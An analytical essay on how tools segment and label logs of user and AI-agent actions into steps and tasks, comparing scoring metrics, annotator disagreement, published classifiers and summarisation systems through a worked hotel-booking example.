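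Newtson also tested whether the same person marks a video consistently. He had 57 students mark eight short silent videos, such as one of a woman setting a table, and mark them again five weeks later. The number of units each person marked correlated between the two sessions at 0.63 to 0.85, depending on whether the instructions asked for small, large or natural units. The number of marks in each two-second interval correlated between sessions at just over 0.6. People who marked many units in one video also tended to mark many in the others, so part of the disagreement between two annotators may be a stable personal preference for finer or coarser steps.

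How finely people divide an activity also depends on the situation. In another of Newtson's experiments, men watched a videotape of someone building a tower from construction toys against a time limit. Those who would receive two dollars if the builder succeeded marked 12 units on average, while those with no money at stake marked about 21. Newtson suspected that excitement made the men with money at stake attend to less.

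Zacks and Tversky (2001), in *Event structure in perception and conception*, describe activities as having parts, as objects do, and call the resulting hierarchy a partonomy. Making a bed, for example, includes putting on the sheet, which includes tucking in a corner. If people perceive activities this way, someone marking small units should also mark most of the boundaries that someone marking large units does.

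In *What's Happening?* (1997), Zacks and Tversky had 32 students watch four activities, including making a bed and assembling a saxophone. Each student marked the largest natural units in one viewing and the smallest in another. On average, a large-unit boundary fell 2.5 seconds from the nearest small-unit boundary, compared with 5.3 seconds expected by chance. The boundaries aligned more closely for familiar activities.

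Zacks and Tversky's other measure gives weaker support. When they divided the videos into one-second bins, coarse and fine marks fell in the same bin 2.50 times per video, against 1.92 by chance. One-second bins are strict, since someone may press the button slightly sooner or later on a second viewing. Still, the result shows that coarse boundaries tend to fall near fine ones, but not that they always coincide.

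Viewers agree much more when a film has clear breaks. In *The limited reach of surprise*, 18 people marked boundaries in films with distinct scenes. At least 11 marked each scene change, and no more than four marked any other moment. These scene changes were easy to identify because each one also moved the action to a new place. In an action log, the nearest equivalent is probably a switch to another application for a different purpose.

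### Does disagreement rule out error?

Someone who has seen all this disagreement might conclude that a tool can't make segmentation errors at all. The argument goes as follows.

1. Competent people divide the same log differently.
2. If competent people divide a log differently, no single segmentation of it is correct.
3. A tool makes a segmentation error only if it departs from the correct segmentation.
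4. Therefore tools make no segmentation errors, and a boundary score only measures how closely a tool shares one person's preferences.

People do disagree about where a step begins and ends, but only to a limited extent. In the Photoshop comparison, the coders agreed on about 27 boundaries and on about 310 events that did not start a step. Eleven extra boundaries came from coders dividing the work into finer or coarser steps. Without those, three disagreements remain and kappa rises to about 0.94.

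Some disagreements have no single right answer. Nothing makes actions 23 to 44 one step rather than two, and the "Save As" click could reasonably belong to either step. Other disagreements are slips, where an annotator overlooked a boundary and would accept it if someone pointed it out. Still others disappear once the annotators have the same use in mind. Liu and colleagues note, for example, that undoing work requires finer steps than an overview of a whole session.

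The argument fails at premise 3. A translator can mistranslate a sentence that has several correct translations. Similarly, a tool makes an error if its segmentation matches none that a competent person would accept.

A tool might put events 12 and 13 of the hotel log, pressing "Pay" and opening a reply to Ana, into a step of their own. Someone who prefers fine steps would separate the two events, while someone who prefers coarse steps might group them, but only along with the rest of the booking and the rest of the message. The tool's step is unreasonable at any level of detail because it joins the end of one activity to the start of another. Nested boundaries make it possible to identify errors like this without first deciding how fine the steps should be.

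The argument still holds to some extent where disagreements aren't nested. If one annotator puts the "Save As" click before the boundary and another puts it after, a tool that does either has made no error, and a score that penalizes it measures only whether it followed a particular convention. The same may be true of many large steps, for which Liu and colleagues could offer no reliable reference. A tool's large steps can reasonably be said to differ from one person's, but it is harder to call them wrong.

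Agreement between annotators doesn't prove they are right. Two people who see only clicks may both assume the agent opened the spreadsheet to check a travel budget, and group the events accordingly. The Photoshop coders could hear the users explain what they were doing, but many logs don't include such explanations.

### Scoring against several people

One way to avoid depending on a single person's preferences is to collect several segmentations and use all of them. Suppose a third reader of the hotel log cuts after events 5, 8 and 12, because returning to the listing seems to complete the detour to the spreadsheet. The three readers now have these boundaries:

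- Reader 1: after 5, 7 and 12
- Reader 2: after 5, 7, 11 and 12
- Reader 3: after 5, 8 and 12

All three readers cut after 5 and 12, two cut after 7, one cuts after 8, and one cuts after 11. Nobody cuts in the other ten gaps. There are at least four ways to score the tool's cuts after 8 and 12 against the readers' cuts, and they give widely different results.

| Method | Tool's score |
|---|---|
| Exact F1 against boundaries that most readers marked | 0.40 |
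| Average exact F1 against each reader | 0.51 |
| Scaled correlation with the share of readers marking each gap | 0.67 |
| Exact F1 against the closest reader | 0.80 |

A vote is a simple way to combine viewers' boundaries, but someone has to choose the threshold. *The neural basis of event segmentation* used boundaries in the film *Forrest Gump* that at least 5 of 16 viewers had marked, so a moment could count as a boundary even if 11 viewers had not marked it. The marks came from *The Hippocampal Film Editor*, where researchers had merged button presses that were close together and recorded how many viewers marked each boundary.

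Keeping those counts preserves information that a vote discards. In *The relationship between event boundary strength and pattern shifts*, a separate group rated how strong each boundary felt and gave higher ratings to boundaries that more viewers had marked. This suggests that a tool should be penalized more for missing a boundary everyone marked than for missing one that a single reader marked.

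To calculate the scaled correlation, *Dynamic data visualizations as events* correlated each person's marks with the share of other people who marked each one-second interval. It then adjusted the result for the lowest and highest correlations possible with the number of marks that person made.

- Segmentation agreement = (r observed − r minimum) / (r maximum − r minimum)

The same formula works with gaps in a log. It measures whether a tool puts its cuts where many people put theirs, but it doesn't penalize a tool for making too few. A summary with a single cut after event 12 would score a perfect 1, even though it has only two steps. Anyone who uses the formula for summaries should also report the number of steps.

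Scoring a tool against the reader whose step boundaries are closest to its own avoids penalizing it for a legitimate choice of step size. However, this method becomes more lenient with every reader added, because each one gives the tool another chance of a match.

With any method, it helps to also report how many unanimous boundaries the tool missed and how many cuts it made where no reader did. The hotel summary missed one unanimous boundary, after event 5, and made no cuts that all three readers rejected. Its late cut after event 8 counted as an error when the summary was scored against the careful reader alone, but another reader would accept it.

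Researchers often treat agreement between people as the upper limit for a tool, reasoning that software can't be expected to match a person better than another person does. The three readers' average pairwise F1 is 0.70 and the tool's is 0.51, so the tool could improve. On the Photoshop logs, the classifier has a precision of 0.51 and a recall of 0.87, which give an F1 of 0.64. The F1 between the coders is roughly 0.79, but the two scores come from different sets of sessions.

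James cites work by Richie and colleagues, who argue that agreement between annotators should not be treated as a hard ceiling on a tool's score. In the hotel example, a tool that placed exactly the boundaries that most readers marked would average 0.84 against the three readers, well above the 0.70 they reach with each other, because it would leave out the choices peculiar to one person. Less desirably, a tool can also exceed the ceiling by learning one annotator's habits. If one person labels nearly all the logs, as in both the Photoshop and MAP studies, a tool trained or tuned on those labels can match them better than a second annotator would.

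## Steps that are too fine or too coarse

The two Photoshop coders disagreed mostly about how finely to divide the work. More coders wouldn't settle such disagreements, because whether a list is over-segmented or under-segmented depends on what the user wants it for. The same list can be too coarse for undoing a mistake and still be longer than anyone needs for checking progress.

### Step size and purpose

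In the hotel example, the careful reader's four steps (search, fetch, book and send) are enough for a user who only wants to know how far the agent has got. A user who wants to undo something needs smaller steps. They might want to remove the saved card but keep the room, or close the spreadsheet to outsiders after the message has gone, so events 11 and 15 each need their own step. The five search events can stay together because they contain nothing to undo. A user checking for mistakes also needs to see events 11 and 15 separately, and may want details that don't help with undoing, such as which spreadsheet the totals came from.

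Suppose a second tool produces eight steps, with cuts after events 5, 7, 10, 11, 12, 14 and 15. These include all three boundaries between the careful reader's four steps, plus four more. If the reader's list is the reference, the tool's precision is 3/7, its F1 is 0.60, and the four extra cuts count as over-segmentation. If the tool's list is the reference instead, F1 stays the same, but the reader's list has a recall of 3/7 and the four cuts it lacks count as under-segmentation.

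The eight steps also vary in size. Ticking one box is a whole step, while five search events make up another. Someone undoing or checking work needs steps of different sizes, and a control that makes every step finer or coarser at once can't provide them. Increasing the detail until the ticked box appears would probably also split the search into typing a city, setting dates and pressing a button.

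### The MAP audit

Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues examined the errors a language model made when it divided computer logs into steps under their MAP scheme. Each step in MAP has a method from a fixed list of 13 (such as search, edit or verify), the specific thing the method applies to, and the type of program or document. For example, a step might be adding page numbers in a text document. A new step begins when any of these three changes, or when the user moves to a different interface. The model, Claude Sonnet 5, places the boundaries and chooses the labels together, without screenshots or a task description.

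Under the stricter rule in the appendix prompt, the model should start a new step only when the objective or the completed outcome changes, or when the user switches to another application or web page. Opening a menu, retrying, correcting an error and verifying a result do not start a new step. In the prompt's sample log, someone adds a video to a presentation in four steps: opening the folder, copying the video, opening the presentation and pasting the video. The two rules can conflict. Because "verify" is one of the 13 methods, checking a document after editing it is a new step under the general rule but part of the edit under the prompt.

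The audit compared the model's output with the 30 hand-annotated logs, most of which had a single annotator. On average, the model's method label matched the annotator's for 79.5 percent of the actions in a log. The passage reporting this result gives 28 logs, while the rest of the paper gives 30. The averages for each group of logs combine to 79.5 percent when all 30 logs are included, so 28 is probably a mistake.

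Agreement was 93.0 percent for five agent logs from the main dataset, but 63.4 percent for five agent logs from the AgentSynth dataset, which were about three times as long. Judging from the paper's other figures, about 37 percent of all actions had an error at the step level. This is much higher than the 20.5 percent implied by the average per log, partly because long logs count for more when all actions are pooled, and possibly because the 37 percent includes errors in the other step-level labels. The weaker result on long logs matters because those are the logs people most need summaries of.

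Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues then inspected 136 of the step-level errors. The counts below follow from their percentages.

| What the model did | Share of errors | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted a boundary | 38.2% | 52 |
| Merged neighbouring steps | 36.8% | 50 |
| Split one step | 18.4% | 25 |
| Gave a correctly bounded step the wrong method | 6.6% | 9 |

Grouping was the problem in 127 of the 136 cases. In one, someone opened a browser, dismissed it, switched to another browser and then searched, and the model treated the whole sequence as one search. A developer who saw only the 79.5 percent figure might try to improve the choice of labels, even though nearly all the inspected errors came from where the steps began and ended. Pure label errors may make up a larger share in tools that write their own phrases, because such tools have more ways to mislabel a step than a model choosing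 from only 13 methods.

Merges outnumbered splits by two to one, but this doesn't show that language models generally prefer long steps, because the prompt lists things that don't justify a step boundary, which pushes the model towards merging. The audit also started from wrong method labels, so it would miss grouping errors that leave every label correct. For example, if the model splits the formatting of a title and subtitle into two steps, every action is still correctly labelled "format". Merging edits to two different paragraphs would also leave the labels correct. Both totals could therefore be too low, and the true ratio could be different.

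### Is a missing boundary worse than an extra one?

Liu and colleagues tuned their Photoshop classifier to favour extra boundaries over missing ones, because they reasoned that users can quickly dismiss an extra boundary but can't easily spot a missing one. In the hotel example, showing "Enter guest details" and "Pay" as separate steps adds one line to the summary, while merging the ticked "save card" box into "Complete the booking" leaves no line about the card. An extra boundary is also easier to repair, because a user can join two neighbouring steps without looking at the events inside them but has to go back to the log to divide a merged step.

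The classifier estimates the probability that each event starts a new step by comparing it with the event before. It uses how similar the commands are, whether the user is working on the same or a related image layer, how long the user paused, and two measures of which pixels changed. Command similarity mattered most, followed by layers and pauses, while the pixel measures had almost no effect.

Relying on similarity makes some steps too coarse and others too fine. In one portrait, the classifier missed the point where the user moved from the face and ear to the teeth and lips, because the layer and the command stayed the same. In a poster session, it added extra step boundaries where the user resized an image while tuning its colours. Corrections also cause errors, because users usually consider fixing a mistake part of the same step, but the classifier detects only a sudden change of command.

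The classifier marks a boundary when the probability exceeds a threshold, which Liu and colleagues set at 0.24. A simple calculation shows what this implies about costs. Suppose a missed boundary is c times as bad as an extra one, and the probability of a boundary at some point is p. Leaving the boundary out has an expected cost of p × c, and marking it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Marking is better when p is above this value:

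- Threshold = 1 / (1 + c)

If a missed boundary and an extra one are equally bad, the threshold should be 0.5. A threshold of 0.24 makes sense if a missed boundary is about 3.2 times as bad as an extra one. This calculation assumes that the classifier's probabilities are accurate. Liu and colleagues chose the threshold by weighing precision against recall, not by estimating how bad each error is.

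The classifier found 87 of every 100 boundaries the human coder marked, but added about 84 that the coder had not (recall 0.87, precision 0.51). The best threshold also varied with the work, from 0.17 for retouching portraits to 0.27 for making posters, so a single threshold won't suit all tasks equally well.

An earlier classifier by Hsiang-Ting Chen and colleagues, which Liu and colleagues use for comparison, had a precision of 0.96 and a recall of about 0.7. It would miss about 30 of every 100 human boundaries and add about 3 extra ones. The two classifiers have almost the same F2 score, which gives more weight to recall than F1 does.

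| For every 100 human boundaries | Liu and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Found | 87 | 70 |
| Missed | 13 | 30 |
| Added | 84 | 3 |
| F2 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Total cost if a miss is 3 times as bad | 123 | 93 |
| Total cost if a miss is 6 times as bad | 162 | 183 |

On these figures, the classifier that marks more boundaries scores better only if a missed boundary is nearly five times as bad as an extra one. The figures don't show which classifier is better overall. Chen and colleagues covered only portrait retouching, with subtasks chosen in advance, which is an easier problem. But preferring recall doesn't determine how many extra boundaries are worth accepting.

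Liu and colleagues also had in mind a user who is undoing their own work. If "undo" reverses too much, that person can see the picture change and will probably remember what they did. A person supervising an agent has no such memory, so they are more likely to miss a merged step. But they also have to read an extra step to find out that it doesn't matter.

The main objection to splitting is that people don't read long lists. A user who stops reading early can miss an action even if it has its own line. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite interviews in which 17 developers described spot-checking agents' work instead of reviewing it fully. They also cite a study of four software engineers whose engagement declined as a task went on. Participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) felt overwhelmed by long records of an agent's actions. Boris Cherny, posting as bcherny, wrote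 that Claude Code's display hides the model's reasoning "since most people don't look at it". This evidence makes the objection plausible, but none of it comes from comparing fine and coarse summaries of the same log.

The disagreement comes down to two probabilities:

- Chance of noticing an action = chance of reading its line × chance that the line mentions it

Splitting steps usually makes the label covering an action more likely to mention it, but makes the user less likely to read that label. Suppose a user reads all of a 20-step summary, and the label covering an unwanted action has a 50 percent chance of mentioning it. The user then has a 50 percent chance of noticing the action. With 40 steps, the label might mention the action 90 percent of the time, but a user who reads only half the lines has a 45 percent chance of noticing it. If they read three quarters of the lines, the chance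 is about 68 percent. These numbers are invented, but a developer could measure the real ones.

How researchers measure errors in step size should depend on what the summary is used for. If people use it to undo work, researchers could count the events users have to restore or reverse by hand because a step was the wrong size. If people use it to follow progress, it would be enough to measure how long users take to say correctly what the agent has finished. If people use it to check the agent's work, researchers could plant an unwanted change in the log and count how many users find it within a fixed time.

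*AgentGUI* (2026) presents an interface for following long agent runs, and its user study separates some of these uses. Eight participants answered timed questions about the agent's overall activity, its outputs, its terminal commands and problems in the run. They averaged 90 seconds per question with the new interface and 145 seconds with an existing one. A test of step size could ask similar questions with the same interface and log, changing only the number of steps.

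Without such a test, the case for splitting a step is strongest when merging would hide something consequential and the whole list is still short enough to read. There is least reason to split routine work, because users would not act on the extra detail. A tool that checks for mistakes should therefore give events like the payment and the sharing change their own lines, and leave the hotel search as one step.

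### Steps that open into smaller steps

A tool can offer more than one step size by nesting small steps inside large ones. The user first sees "Book the room" and can open it to find "Enter guest details", "Save the card" and "Pay". This suits people who usually want an overview and occasionally want detail. It also helps when annotators disagree only about how finely to divide the log, since the same hierarchy can include both sets of steps.

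Liu and colleagues built such hierarchies in two ways. The first is to raise the classifier's threshold. For a poster session, they used 0.24 for the small steps and 0.64 for the larger ones. Any boundary that passes the higher threshold also passes the lower one, so the small steps always fit inside the large ones. The second is to join the two most similar neighbouring steps repeatedly until only one remains. The tool can cut the resulting tree at different depths in different parts of the session, so it could produce the uneven steps that checking requires, although similarity alone wouldn't show where the fine ones belong.

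Jiang and colleagues define each level separately instead of adjusting one threshold. A lower-level step groups the events that produce one meaningful change in a file or other object, and a higher-level step groups the changes that serve one local objective. A language model finds the lower-level steps by working backwards through the log, because only later events confirm that a change is complete. It then finds the higher-level steps by working forwards, because the earlier context shows when the user starts a new objective.

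Their system then builds goals above these levels and recognises repetition. If someone sets up an account and tests the sign-in for several reviewers, the system can record the procedure once, to be repeated for each account. This shortens the list without merging different kinds of work, but the user can notice a wrong account only if the label for the repetition names the accounts.

Nesting helps only if users open the right steps. "Email Ana the figures" accurately describes what the agent was asked to do, but it gives users no reason to look inside for a change to the spreadsheet's sharing settings. A wrong label can also lead users to the wrong step. In the tool's original summary, "Find a hotel" includes copying the March totals, but a user who wanted to know where the figures came from would open the email step. Adding more levels below these steps doesn't solve either problem.

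A cautious user who opened every step would read ten lines, compared with eight in the flat list. The ten lines are the careful reader's four main steps, three parts of the booking and three parts of the message. The hierarchy saves reading only when users can tell from the top labels which steps they can leave closed.

The upper levels may also have boundaries in the wrong places. In the poster session, both of Liu and colleagues' methods missed about half of the high-level boundaries the human coder marked. Those human labels were unreliable, so the methods' true error rate is uncertain. Still, a correct small step under the wrong parent can be harder to find than the same step in a flat list.

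Release notes from Anthropic (2026) show that by 27 January 2026 Claude Code was collapsing groups of file reads and searches. In February, users complained about the top line "Read 4 files", which did not help them decide whether to open the group. Several wanted only the file paths, without the agent's reasoning and full output.

Cherny, posting as bcherny, replied that the team had changed the program's verbose mode to show the paths and had put further detail behind a keyboard shortcut. He wrote that most users preferred the condensed display, which the company had tried internally for over a month, but he gave no figures. On 17 February, Anthropic added the current file or search pattern beneath the summary line while a group is active. This helps someone watching the agent work, but the release note includes no mention of such detail for finished groups.

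Extra lines also burden some readers more than others. In the discussion of Boris Cherny's post, a screen-reader user objected that the new display offered a choice between "no information" and "all information". A screen reader speaks lines one after another, so its user can't skip past unwanted ones as a sighted user can. The old display's inline file paths had given this user a useful middle level of detail, which opening a collapsed group did not replace.

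## Interleaved tasks merged into one step

Nesting can't separate interleaved tasks, because a group of neighbouring steps is still an unbroken run of events. In the hotel example, the hotel task occupies events 1 to 5 and 8 to 12, and the task for Ana occupies events 6 to 7 and 13 to 16. Any unbroken step that covers all of one task also covers part of the other, so neither task can have a step of its own.

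The contiguity assumption does little harm for small steps, such as filling in a form. It often fails for whole tasks, because people and agents put work aside and return to it. Jiang and colleagues found switches to another task in 61 percent of 38 recordings, even though each person had only one assigned task.

### Where the assumption enters

Many tools assume that each step is a continuous part of the log, so they merge only adjacent segments. The pipeline of Wang and colleagues, which Padmakumar and colleagues reuse, works this way. When the user returns to a task after a detour, such a tool can either start a new step, unconnected to the earlier one, or include the detour in a single long step.

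The assumption also appears in research on robotic process automation, in which software bots repeat office routines such as copying records from a spreadsheet into a web form. To find routines worth automating, researchers look for repeated sequences in action logs. In *Identifying Candidate Routines for Robotic Process Automation From Unsegmented UI Logs* (2020), Leno, Augusto and colleagues describe a method designed for routines that follow one another. The method builds a graph of which action directly follows which. When a user finishes one record and starts the next, the graph loops back to an earlier action, and the method cuts the log there.

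They tested the method on recordings of 50 student-record transfers and 50 reimbursement requests. When all the transfers came before all the requests, or the other way round, it found the correct number of segments, 100. When the two kinds alternated, it found only 50, because it relies on repetition and each transfer followed by a request formed a repeating pattern. This was only a mild form of interleaving, since each transfer and each request apparently stayed in one piece.

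The method found no correct routines in the log of a university employee who kept switching between several worksheets to look at them. A later version of the work, *Discovering Executable Routine Specifications From User Interaction Logs* (Leno, Augusto and colleagues, 2021), names overlapping routines as a limitation and suggests searching the whole log for overlapping patterns instead of cutting it up first.

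*Accurate and Noise-Tolerant Extraction of Routine Logs in Robotic Process Automation* (De Leoni, Khan and Agostinelli, 2025) describes a more recent method that still starts by cutting the log into pieces. It cuts after every "completion action", such as sending an email. Someone has to specify these actions in advance. The method then clusters pieces that contain similar actions. This can bring together pieces from distant parts of the log, but it treats them as repetitions of one routine rather than parts of one task.

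If "Pay" and "Send" are the completion actions in the hotel log, this method produces two pieces, events 1 to 12 and events 13 to 16. The events for copying the March totals end up in the hotel piece, and clustering can't remove them because it only moves whole pieces.

### Scoring tasks that return

Boundary scores don't measure whether a tool has connected the right pieces. Suppose two tools both cut a log correctly, after events 5, 7 and 12. The first correctly links searching for a hotel to booking it, and fetching the totals to sending the message. The second links the search to the message and the fetching to the booking. Both tools get perfect boundary scores, but the second gets both tasks wrong.

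Partition measures compare groups of events regardless of where the events are in the log. A common one, the adjusted Rand index, uses pairs of events. A reference pair is two events that belong to the same task in the reference, a tool pair is two events that the tool puts in the same group, and a shared pair is both. Like kappa, the index corrects for chance.

- Expected pairs = reference pairs × tool pairs / all pairs
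- Adjusted Rand index = (shared pairs − expected pairs) / (average of reference pairs and tool pairs − expected pairs)

A perfect match scores 1, and a match no better than chance scores about 0.

Grouping by completion actions would put events 1 to 12 in one group and events 13 to 16 in another. Sixteen events form 120 pairs. The hotel task has ten events and the task for Ana has six, which gives 45 + 15 = 60 reference pairs. The tool's groups have twelve and four events, which gives 66 + 6 = 72 tool pairs. The first group contains all ten hotel events and two of Ana's, and the second contains four of Ana's, so there are 45 + 1 + 6 = 52 shared pairs. The number expected by chance is 60 × 72 / 120 = 36. The index is (52 − 36) / (66 − 36) = 16/30, or about 0.53.

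The table compares this result with other groupings of the same log. The boundary score is exact F1 against the careful reader's cuts after 5, 7 and 12.

| Steps and how the tool connects them | Boundary F1 | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|
| Careful reader's steps, connected correctly | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Careful reader's steps, but fetching the totals is a separate task | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Careful reader's steps, each a separate task | 1.00 | 0.45 |
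| Careful reader's steps, connected wrongly (search with message, fetching with booking) | 1.00 | −0.05 |
| Events 1–12 and 13–16 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| The tool's original three steps, each a separate task | 0.40 | 0.27 |

None of the 32,768 ways to cut this log into unbroken runs scores above 0.53 if each run counts as a task.

The index has two weaknesses. It penalises splitting a task in two, so the careful reader's four steps, which never mix the two tasks, score lower than the grouping that does. It therefore makes sense only for groups that the tool presents as tasks. It also gives every event the same weight. If the tool's only error is to file one hotel event under Ana's task, the index is 0.75, whether that event is the payment or the return to the listing.

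### How Task Model Induction separates tasks

Jiang and colleagues' system, Task Model Induction, doesn't assume that each task occupies one unbroken stretch of the log. It isn't given a list of tasks or told how many there are.

It first works out what each event did. A model that reads images receives the recorded operation and the screenshots from before and after the event, then describes the action, the application and the item the user acted on. The prompts limit the description to the immediate operation and the use of the later screenshot to clarifying what changed. This keeps the model from inferring the user's larger purpose too early.

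A language model then forms the two levels of steps described earlier. It works backwards to form the small steps and forwards to form the larger ones, which Jiang and colleagues call activities.

Next, the system assigns each activity to a task in the order of the log. For every task found so far, it keeps a short summary and a few identifiers, such as file names, project names and people. A new activity joins the task whose summary and identifiers are closest to it in meaning, or starts a new task if none fits. The identifiers matter because a task can look quite different from one application to the next. For example, a summary alone might not connect a code folder called "study-frontend" with the web address of a review trial, although both refer to the same website.

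On the hotel log, the process might go like this:

1. The hotel search starts a task with the identifiers "Lyon" and the name of the hotel site.
2. Copying the March totals fits nothing in that profile, so it starts a second task, with the name of the spreadsheet and "March" as identifiers.
3. The booking matches "Lyon" and joins the first task.
4. The message to Ana contains the March totals and joins the second task.

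The fourth assignment is the hardest because events 6 and 7 contain no mention of Ana. The system has to recognise the totals in the message instead. The prompt helps by instructing the model to file messages by subject rather than putting them all into a general communication task.

Because the system assigns activities to tasks one at a time, it can split a single task into several if the objective drifts or the task resumes after a long interruption. It therefore reviews all the tasks together at the end and merges those with the same objective.

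### The interleaving test

To test this, Jiang and colleagues used the shuffled logs described earlier, which they spliced from Wang and colleagues' single-task recordings. They made three logs for each combination of task count (2 to 15) and number of pieces per task (2 to 4), for a total of 126.

The adjusted Rand index averaged 0.974, and the number of tasks the system found differed from the true number by 0.48 on average. More switching made the problem only slightly harder. Going from two pieces per task to four lowered the index from 0.980 to 0.968 and raised the error in the task count from 0.29 to 0.64. The lowest average index for any combination was 0.902, for three tasks in four pieces each.

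The system couldn't separate tasks just by sorting events by application, because 96.7 percent of task pairs shared at least one application. The figure was still 70.4 percent after excluding browsers and system utilities. In 112 of the 126 logs, or 88.9 percent, at least one pair of tasks came from the same professional domain, such as design or data analysis. Jiang and colleagues report 88.9 percent as the share of pairs, but that can't be right for 15 tasks spread over five domains, and the figure is probably the share of logs.

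To see what went wrong, they inspected a sample of 1,000 boundaries, which carried 1,107 task labels.

| Result | Labels |
|---|---|
| Correct, or not one of the failures below | 871 |
| Part of a task treated as a separate task | 68 |
| Screen-recording operations treated as a task | 25 |
| Tasks confused because they shared a workspace | 24 |
| Other | 12 |

The most common failure was treating a subgoal, such as cleaning data before analysing it, as a separate task. This resembles the disputes over step size, since data cleaning could be a task in its own right. The recorder failures occurred because the recording software's setup and screenshot operations appeared throughout the log. The shared-workspace failures are more worrying for a summary because they mix up work that really is separate, for example when two data-analysis tasks involve editing the same notebook.

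The counts in the table add up to 1,000, and the published percentages use that base too, so 107 of the 1,107 labels are missing. The published failure rate is 12.9 percent, but the true rate could be from 11.7 to 21.3 percent, depending on how many of the missing labels were failures.

### How far the result carries

The test shows that a language model can reconnect long stretches of quite different work. It gives much less information about short detours, which are common in practice. Every piece in the composite logs had at least ten activities, while the real task switches that Jiang and colleagues found in the recordings had a median length of only five steps, the smaller units that make up activities. The hotel log has only about four activities, too few for even one piece.

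Short detours are harder for this system because the prompt for forming activities still requires each one to be an unbroken run of events. If the model puts events 1 to 8 into one activity called "choose a hotel", that activity also includes copying the totals, and no later stage splits activities. Jiang and colleagues traced failures in about 6 percent of the goals in their finished task models to this stage, mainly to activities that merged two intentions.

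The final merging pass can also hide small tasks, because its prompt allows the model to absorb "tiny opportunistic one-off" tasks into a larger one nearby. That makes sense for someone studying how an office works, but for a user checking an agent, a small task that nobody asked for may be the most important thing in the log.

The index would barely fall when a small task is merged into a much larger one. If a log contains two tasks of 50 activities each and a third of three, and the system merges the third into one of the others, the index is still 0.94. The task count would be off by one, which is a reason to report both figures.

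The recordings contained some real detours, but the reference counted them as part of the assigned task. About a third of the 68 promoted subgoals were personal activities unrelated to that task. The system was arguably right to separate them, but the scoring counted this as an error.

The composite logs were also unlike ordinary work in other ways:

- Each log contained at most one recording of any task, so the system never had to separate two hotel bookings or two similar customer requests.
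- The random shuffle could put the end of a task before its beginning. It could also leave tasks unbroken, which should happen a third of the time with two tasks in two pieces each.
- Jiang and colleagues tested no other method on these logs, so it isn't clear how much of the 0.974 a simpler one could achieve.

Yin, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *FOCAL*, tested a system that summarises desktop activity on the user's own computer. They built 100 sessions, averaging 16.5 actions each, in which a short visit to YouTube interrupted a longer creative task. The system first assigns each action to a task using only the application name and window title, then keeps separate notes for each task.

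The full system found the correct number of tasks in 81 percent of these sessions. A simple summariser that described every screenshot and then summarised the descriptions together did so in 3 percent. The simple summariser probably counted the resumed task as a third task, since it did about as well as the full system on the other sessions, where it scored 72 percent and the full system scored 69.

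A version of the system with one set of notes for all tasks also counted correctly in 80 percent of the interrupted sessions, so assigning actions to tasks fixed the count. Yin and colleagues also scored each summary on how many key facts it placed under the right task, penalising a misplaced fact twice as heavily as a missing one. Separate notes improved this score from 0.30 to 0.80. A standard measure of textual similarity was almost the same for the full system and the simple summariser (0.854 and 0.855), so it would not have revealed the problem.

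These results support separating tasks before summarising them, but the detours were easy to recognise because a YouTube window title looks nothing like a video editor's. The count can also be correct even if some actions were assigned to the wrong task.

Neither test covered events that serve two tasks, such as opening the inbox once and reading both a hotel offer and Ana's request. Both systems assign each item to exactly one task, and the adjusted Rand index requires the reference to do the same. To allow shared events, a researcher could score each task separately, measuring the share of the task's events that the tool found and the share of the events the tool assigned to the task that belong to it. The inbox event could then count towards both tasks.

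### Several agents writing to one log

Tasks interleave much more finely when agents work in parallel. If one agent books the hotel while another handles the figures for Ana, their events may alternate one by one in a shared log. A tool that starts by grouping consecutive events into steps would then group almost nothing correctly.

The simplest remedy is to record which agent produced each event and separate the log by agent before cutting it. De Leoni and colleagues describe the same operation for logs from several workers, assuming that one worker carries out each routine from start to finish. Agents often won't work this way. One agent might fetch the totals and another send them, or one agent might do both tasks in turn. The agent's name therefore helps identify the task, but a tool still has to connect parts of the same task done by different agents and separate different tasks done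 by the same agent.

Even with a single agent, results can be matched to the wrong tool calls if the agent issues several calls before any results come back. Jiang and colleagues encountered this problem when they adapted logs from coding agents. If there are fewer results than calls, they treat the earliest calls as having no output and match the remaining calls to the results in order. This works when the calls without output come first. But if an agent reads a spreadsheet and then changes its sharing settings, and only the read returns output, the rule would attach the spreadsheet's contents to the sharing change. A label based on that output could then describe the change as reading data. An identifier that ties each result to its call would prevent this.

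Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Yin and colleagues tested their methods on logs from several agents working at once, so how well the methods would work on such logs is unknown.

### Showing a task that returns

Once a tool has separated the tasks, it has to show them in a way the user can understand, for example by grouping the steps by task.

| Task | Steps |
|---|---|
| Hotel in Lyon | Search for a hotel (events 1–5), book the room (events 8–12) |
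| March figures for Ana | Fetch the totals (events 6–7), send the totals (events 13–16) |

Yin and colleagues' system also organises its output by task, which suits a user who wants to know whether each request is finished. The event numbers show that something interrupted the hotel task. A plain summary per task would hide that interruption.

Grouping makes it harder to follow the order of events across tasks. If the message to Ana contained the room price by mistake, the user would need to see what the agent had open just before it wrote the message. Grouping is also awkward while the agent is still working, because a resumed task adds a line earlier in the list, where the user may no longer be looking.

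The alternative is to keep the steps in order and put the task's name on each line, such as "Hotel: search", "Ana: fetch the totals", "Hotel (continued): book the room" and "Ana: send the totals". This takes a little more reading, but it makes a step easier to find when the tool assigns it to the wrong task. If the tool groups steps by task and files the hotel payment under Ana, a user who opens only the hotel group won't see it. In a chronological list, the payment would have the wrong task name but would still appear right after the guest details. For an agent's log, the chronological list is probably the safer default until tools can assign short steps reliably, with the grouped view available for checking progress.

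## Labels that name the usual purpose instead of the actual one

A tool can put every event in the right step and task and still get the purpose wrong. It has to infer the purpose, and the easiest guess is what people usually want when they take the same actions.

Suppose the user in the hotel example asks the agent to book the room only if the total, with taxes and fees, is under €400. The site shows this total only on the final confirmation page, after the customer presses "Pay". The agent presses "Reserve", types the guest details, presses "Pay", reads a total of €430 and leaves the page without confirming. The tool again labels these events "Complete the booking", and the user concludes that they have a room in Lyon.

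### Action, outcome and purpose

A label can report what the agent did, what this achieved, or what it was for. Accurate labels for the example would be:

- **Action:** pressed "Pay" and left the next page without confirming
- **Outcome:** found that the total is €430, with no room booked
- **Purpose:** check the total against the user's limit

The label "Complete the booking" is wrong about both the outcome and the purpose. The hotel's records would show that the outcome is wrong, but no similar record exists for the purpose.

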